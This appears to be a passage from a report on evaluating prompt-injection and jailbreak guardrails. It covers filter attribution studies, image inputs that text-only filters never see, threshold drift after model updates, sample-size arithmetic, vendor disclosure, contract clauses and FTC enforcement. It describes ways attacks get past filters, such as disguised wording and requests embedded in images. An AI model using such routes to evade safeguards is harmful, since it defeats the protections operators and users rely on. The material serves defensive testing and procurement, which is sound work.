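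In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI is more doubtful about filters than Microsoft is. It says filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks, often because the filters lack the necessary context. OpenAI prefers to limit the harm a misled agent can do, for example by asking the user before the agent sends sensitive information to a third party.

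The two sides therefore agree that a filter can't guarantee safety, and disagree mainly about how much a reduction in risk is worth. A filter that stops most attacks is useful if the ones it misses cause limited, reversible damage. But having a filter is a poor reason to give an agent a permission that would otherwise be too dangerous. Commenting on a test in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, Willison (2026) has since acknowledged that developers' training of their models seems to have made injections much harder, but he still advises against systems in which one could do irreversible damage. Even if those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about one in 2,000.

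### Who produced the refusal

Language models refuse many harmful requests by themselves, so a test of a whole system that counts all refusals together can overstate how much the filter blocks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the model's refusals and the filter's separately in their August 2026 study, *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

The method works because the guardrail and the model can't both refuse the same prompt. When the guardrail Zhang and colleagues tested flags a prompt, it returns a fixed refusal message and the model never receives the prompt. They counted the guardrail's blocks by searching for exact copies of that message, and used a language model to judge which of the other responses were refusals. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals. Anyone who has the responses from an earlier test and knows the fixed message can calculate the share without running the test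 again.

Researchers tested WildGuard, a downloadable text classifier, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each combination used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and two of the three settings disguised the wording of the requests.

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
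| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that a typical results table would describe all three settings the same way. In the realistic text setting, WildGuard made fewer than half of the refusals that a reader would attribute to it.

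The share still doesn't show how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires a comparison with the unprotected model. With one type of disguise, 57% of the attacks on InternVL3 succeeded without a guardrail and 48% succeeded with WildGuard. WildGuard blocked 28 requests but reduced the number of successful attacks by only nine, which suggests that about two-thirds of the attacks it blocked would have failed without it.

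The 99% setting can easily occur in a test but not in deployment, where the filter receives only what the attacker sends. A benchmark often stores the original request alongside the disguised version, and a tester's software may pass the original to the filter while sending the disguised version to the model. This makes the filter's task much easier than it would be in deployment. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, WildGuard reduced successful attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when given the disguised text, and by 38 to 59 points when given the original.

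The same mistake had an even larger effect on ECSO, a defence that asks the model to check its own answer and, if necessary, write a new one. On one of Google's Gemini models, ECSO appeared to cut the attack success rate by 63 points when it had the original request. With only the text an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points, which could be chance. Most of the difference came from the final step, where the model was answering the plain request instead of the disguised one. A further experiment showed that the original request made almost no difference to ECSO's harm check, where Zhang and colleagues had predicted it would help most. A third defence, which rewords the prompt and takes a majority vote, scored about the same either way.

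Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in published test software. The reference code for ECSO has only one field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They also found that a widely used benchmark stores both versions together without marking which is which. Their audit of four other programs found no other published score inflated by this problem, so the findings are evidence of a risk but not of a widespread error.

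The exact shares apply only to this guardrail, two models and two disguises. Zhang and colleagues chose the calculation after collecting the first results, but they then correctly predicted the pattern for 20 new combinations. None of the guardrails was a commercial service. Commercial claims have the same attribution problem, however, because how often a protected application refuses attacks also depends on the model the vendor chose.

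### Inputs outside the filter's coverage

The 0% share reflects limited coverage, not poor accuracy, because WildGuard reads only text. In a separate test, it flagged all 100 harmful requests in text form, and the text version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 81. Neither flagged any of the requests in images, or any of 200 harmless requests in images, because the images never reached them. A detection rate measured on text therefore can't be applied to images.

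The model behind the filter determines how much such a gap matters. When requests came in images, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 without any help from a text-only guardrail, and InternVL3 and a guardrail that reads images together refused all 100. Attacks on Pixtral, which was much less cautious, succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

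Coverage also depends on the customer's setup. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Azure Prompt Shields*, Microsoft's service checks documents only if the customer's software supplies them. Mozilla.ai advises treating the service as one useful signal among several defences, "not a complete mitigation".

### Why scores expire

Vendors cite frequent updates as a strength, but these updates also make their scores go out of date. Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields for new attack techniques, and it has added Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions.

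Default settings can also change between models. Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those on its earlier models, so they block more borderline requests and produce more false positives. A customer who switched models without changing any settings would get a different operating point.

A detector's score can become outdated even if the product stays the same. Lakera notes that the inputs to an application "drift week by week", so a false-positive rate measured on last year's messages may not hold for this year's. Replacing the language model behind a filter also changes the protection, because the new model may refuse attacks that the old one followed, or the reverse.

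For some detectors, updating the underlying language model changes the scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers. The study set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model and left the probe and threshold unchanged. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one.

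The area under the curve, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign inputs, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more benign prompts cross the old threshold. A team that checked only the ranking would miss that the probe was raising 15 times as many false alarms.

Unlike these probes, most commercial services score the text itself with their own classifier, so the filter's scores don't change when a customer switches language models. But many of those classifiers are language models too. If a vendor updated one and kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate could shift in a similar way, even though the customer had changed nothing.

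## How a buyer can check a claimed detection rate

Buyers can test a filter on their own application before signing a contract, and repeat the test after each update. It helps to set the labelling rule and threshold before seeing the results, because buyers may otherwise be tempted to choose ones that favour a preferred product.

### Benign traffic, attacks and labels

The buyer first draws a random sample of the application's benign inputs, spread over several weeks. Typed questions, retrieved documents and tool results need separate samples, because a detector can do well on one and badly on another. For an agent, the buyer can collect benign tool results by replaying tool calls with no attacker present, as Liu did. Real traffic may include a few attacks, but the buyer only needs to read the inputs that the filter flags and exclude any real attacks from the count of false positives.

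If the vendor hosts the filter, the buyer may have to remove personal data before testing. Replacing it with realistic substitutes is better than leaving blanks, because a change in format can change the scores.

A random sample will contain few of the harmless texts that most resemble attacks, so the buyer also needs a set of those. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a commercial laboratory's test plan for guardrails, has eight false-positive scenarios that the buyer could use as a checklist. They include security training material, malicious text quoted for analysis, order numbers that resemble passwords, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and long contracts. The buyer should keep results on this set separate from the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

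The attacks should be new to the vendor, so the buyer can't rely on public collections. The buyer can write attacks against its own application and plant them in its own emails, support tickets or database records. It can also mix sources so that no single author's style dominates. For most categories of harmful request, *BELLS-O* used 30 requests written by hand, 40 from existing collections and 30 generated by a language model.

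Buyers who hire testers to write the attacks can use *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to tell realistic testing from services that offer only jailbreak prompts. It covers companies that sell attack testing, not those that sell guardrails. If a vendor hosts its own filter, the vendor receives every attack used in a test, so the buyer should keep some back for the next test.

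Before running the filter, the buyer writes down what counts as an attack. Following the BIPIA benchmark, Liu separates planted instructions into three kinds. Some make an agent do something consequential, such as sending money, some give it an unrelated task, and some only change how it answers the user, for example by reversing the text. A bank might count only the first kind, while a publisher might count all three. Ambiguous texts can go into a separate group with its own flag rate. At least two people should label each text. Two members of the *BELLS-O* team approved every request in their content-moderation set and reviewed their disagreements together.

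### How many benign inputs

The buyer then sets the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate. If an application receives 20,000 benign inputs a day and its staff can handle 100 false alarms a day, the limit is 0.5%, which is also the maximum rate that Check Point advertised for Lakera.

If a filter has a false-positive rate of *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* independent benign inputs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *f* at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, that limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a filter raises no false alarms on 600 benign inputs, the test therefore supports only a claim that its rate is below 0.5%. A claim of "below 0.05%" needs 6,000 inputs without a false alarm.

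The rule gives only an upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider, so a result of zero false alarms on the 300 benign requests in *BELLS-O* is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, rather than 1%.

A single false alarm raises the number of inputs needed by more than half.

| False alarms seen | Inputs needed for "below 0.5%" | Inputs needed for "below 0.05%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 6,000 |
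| 1 | 950 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 15,500 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 21,000 |

A test with the minimum of 600 inputs, which allows no false alarms, will often fail a good product. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of passing. With 1,550 inputs and three false alarms allowed, the same filter would pass about 93% of the time. The buyer has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding inputs until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

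### How many attacks

The rule of three also works for missed attacks. A filter that catches all of 150 attacks has a detection rate above 98% at 95% confidence. When there are some misses, Wilson's formula gives a good 95% interval for a measured rate *p* on *n* attacks, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable near 100%. For 98 catches out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 100.7%.

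| Attacks caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 294 of 300 | 98% | 95.7% to 99.1% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 98% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

A test on 100 attacks can't distinguish a filter that misses one attack in 15 from one that misses one in 150. To establish a detection rate "above 98%" in a test on 1,000 attacks, a filter could miss no more than 12, so catching 980 wouldn't be enough.

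These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, not attackers who invent something new.

### Why near-duplicates weaken the result

This arithmetic assumes that each input is an independent trial. Suppose a buyer's 600 benign inputs are 60 form letters, each repeated with ten different customers' names. If the filter treats every copy of a letter alike, the buyer has run only 60 trials, and a result with no false positives shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 5%.

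Verdicts on real near-duplicates are usually partly correlated. To approximate the equivalent number of independent inputs, it is common to divide the number of inputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of texts in each group and *r* is the correlation between verdicts within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 inputs are equivalent to about 109 independent inputs, and the limit is about 2.7%.

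A buyer can find near-duplicates automatically. Goehausen and Sousa compared texts by their overlapping five-character strings and grouped two texts if they shared about 80% or more of those strings. Counting the groups as well as the texts gives a more realistic sample size. This method won't catch paraphrases, which can also make a sample look larger than it is.

### Setting the threshold and measuring the rates

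The buyer sets the threshold on one benign sample and measures the false-positive rate on another. Using one sample for both would make the filter look better than it is, as Liu acknowledges. Setting the threshold on data from earlier weeks and measuring on data from later weeks comes closest to real use, provided that near-duplicates stay on the same side of the split.

The calibration sample must be large too. With 2,000 benign inputs and a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, the buyer sets the threshold at the score that flags ten of them. The true rate at that threshold could plausibly be between 0.24% and 0.85%, so the buyer uses the second sample to check whether it meets the target.

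F1 is a poor guide to the threshold, because very different thresholds can give almost the same F1. When Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold with the best F1 in each of five training runs, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 on the held-out texts stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%.

Some products offer only a few sensitivity levels. The buyer can measure the detection and false-positive rates at each level on the calibration sample, choose the level that catches the most attacks within the false-positive limit, and confirm the result on the second sample. A product that returns only yes or no has one operating point, so the buyer can set its rivals to match its false-positive rate.

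### An invented comparison

The numbers below are invented. Products A and B screen the same 1,000 attacks and 4,000 benign inputs, with no near-duplicates. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Setting | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor's default | 96% / 4% | 88% / 0.5% |
| Both at 0.5% false positives | 75% / 0.5% | 88% / 0.5% |
| Both at 4% false positives | 96% / 4% | 92% / 4% |

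At the default settings, product A catches 80 more attacks than product B, so A's vendor could advertise the higher detection rate. But A also raises 160 false alarms, compared with B's 20. When the buyer sets both products to a 0.5% false-alarm rate, B catches 130 more attacks than A.

A buyer who could tolerate 4% would still be right to choose A. Neither product is better at every setting, so the buyer needs to decide on its limit before seeing the results.

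### Lost tasks and delay

The last step is to run complete tasks through the filter and count how many a false alarm would stop. Each task counts once, however many checks it contains. The rule of three applies again, so no stopped tasks in 300 supports a claim of "below 1%". Liu resampled whole tasks to calculate the uncertainty in the AgentDojo results. With only 97 tasks, the share that PIGuard would stop has a 95% interval of 51% to 70%.

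An average delay can hide slow responses, so the buyer should also record the delay that only 5% of checks exceed. If delays are independent, an agent that makes 20 checks has a 64% chance of hitting at least one of those slow responses. The buyer should take these measurements on its own servers under normal load. *BELLS-O* timed systems on one request at a time, so its figures don't show how those systems slow down when busy.

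### What a vendor should publish

For a buyer to reproduce an advertised rate, the vendor would have to publish at least the following.

| Fact | Reason |
|---|---|
| The measure's formula and the four counts behind it | Readers can recalculate every rate and spot mistakes |
| Detection and false-positive rates at the same setting | Either rate alone can look as good as the vendor likes |
| Threshold or sensitivity level | Another tester needs it to reach the same operating point |
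| Product version, region and test date | The vendor may since have replaced the detector |
| Checkpoint, languages, text formats and any system prompt | The same detector can score very differently on other inputs |
| Labelling rule, with borderline examples | One verdict can be a catch under one rule and a false alarm under another |
| Number of texts from each source, before and after merging near-duplicates | These numbers determine the margin of error |
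| Overlap with training data, and the search method | Familiar texts can inflate the score |
| Treatment of errors, timeouts and overlong texts | Leaving them out can raise the detection rate |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | The vendor gains from a high score |
| The test texts, or a laboratory that holds them | Nobody can repeat a test without its texts |

Most vendors leave out much of this. A vendor that wants to keep its test texts private could give them to an independent laboratory.

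### What contracts promise and forbid

The contract determines what the seller owes if the product falls short. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, sells a guardrail called Prisma AIRS. In its *End User License Agreement* (2025), the company warrants that its subscriptions will "perform materially to Published Specifications", which it defines as user manuals, product data sheets and similar documents. The warranty might therefore cover a detection rate on a data sheet, but probably not one in a press release.

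Even then, Palo Alto Networks promises only to correct the product or, if it decides it can't, to refund prepaid fees for the part that didn't comply. It expressly doesn't promise protection against all threats.

The same agreement forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available" any benchmark, performance or comparison test that they or their contractors run. Customers can still test the product and act on the results, but the word "disclose" may bar them from sharing those results even privately with another buyer. The agreement generally caps each side's direct damages at the greater of $1 million or the price paid. That cap doesn't apply to breaches of the use restrictions, which include the ban on publishing tests. A customer could therefore face a larger claim for publishing a bad result than the company would face for the product failure that the test revealed.

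Such bans are common in the software industry. Trellix's *End User License Agreement* (2026), from another general security company, forbids publishing benchmark tests without written permission. Courts may not enforce these bans. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* describes a dispute over a ban by the software company Network Associates on disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent. eWeek's *Score One for Benchmarks* reports that a New York court ruled against the company, but that many smaller publishers had already given in to pressure not to release results. TechTarget examined a similar clause in a Cisco licence for networking software and found the law unclear. Neither the Network Associates case nor the Cisco clause concerned a guardrail.

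A buyer with enough bargaining power could write its own test into the contract, specifying the attack set, the labelling rule, the false-positive limit and the minimum detection rate. It could also reserve the right to end the contract if the product fails that test after an update, and ask for permission to share the results.

### Testing laboratories

Independent laboratories can publish test results that customers may not. SecureIQLab, which paid for its own test, considered 18 products, including Lakera, Prisma AIRS and Google's Model Armor. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results and can't withdraw just because they scored badly. If a vendor withdraws after testing for an accepted reason, such as the product not yet being on general sale, the report lists the product as "Tested, not published". However, SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, so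 it has some interest in results that vendors will want to advertise.

SecureIQLab planned to publish comparative results in July 2026, but none appear to be public yet. Its security scores combine blocking and logging, so they aren't detection rates. A product gets full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, and 25% for one it logs but lets through. A product that detected and logged every attack but blocked only half would score 62.5%. SecureIQLab also tests products on the vendors' recommended default settings, so its results may not apply to a customer who has changed those settings.

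F5 already cites a SecureIQLab evaluation in its marketing, saying that adding its AI Guardrails product raised "LLM security effectiveness from 19% to 97%". The sentence gives no false-positive rate, and "effectiveness" is as unclear as CrowdStrike's "efficacy".

Another laboratory, NSS Labs (2026), announced a method with hundreds of thousands of attack variations that vendors don't fully see in advance. It tests each product on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is a good way to hold vendors to their own descriptions, but products are harder to compare when their vendors document different features. The laboratory also has some ties to the industry it tests. IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported the laboratory's earlier white paper on testing them.

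### Advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that is misleading or lacks evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a case about a product that classified text as human-written or AI-generated, rather than a guardrail. Workado advertised it as more than 98% accurate and claimed that its accuracy held for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT.

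The FTC alleged that Workado lacked evidence for the claim and that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. In testing, the model was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text. The alleged fault closely resembles that of a guardrail vendor that tests its detector on familiar prompts and advertises the result for every kind of input.

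The FTC approved its final order against Workado in August 2025 by three votes to none. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI-content detectors only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed order would also have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which is close to the disclosure that guardrail buyers need.

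The order binds only Workado, and it settled the allegations, so no court ruled on what evidence a 98% claim requires. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested its model. A guardrail vendor that advertises 99% would be wise to keep its test records, but a buyer can't yet count on the FTC to make the vendor publish them.
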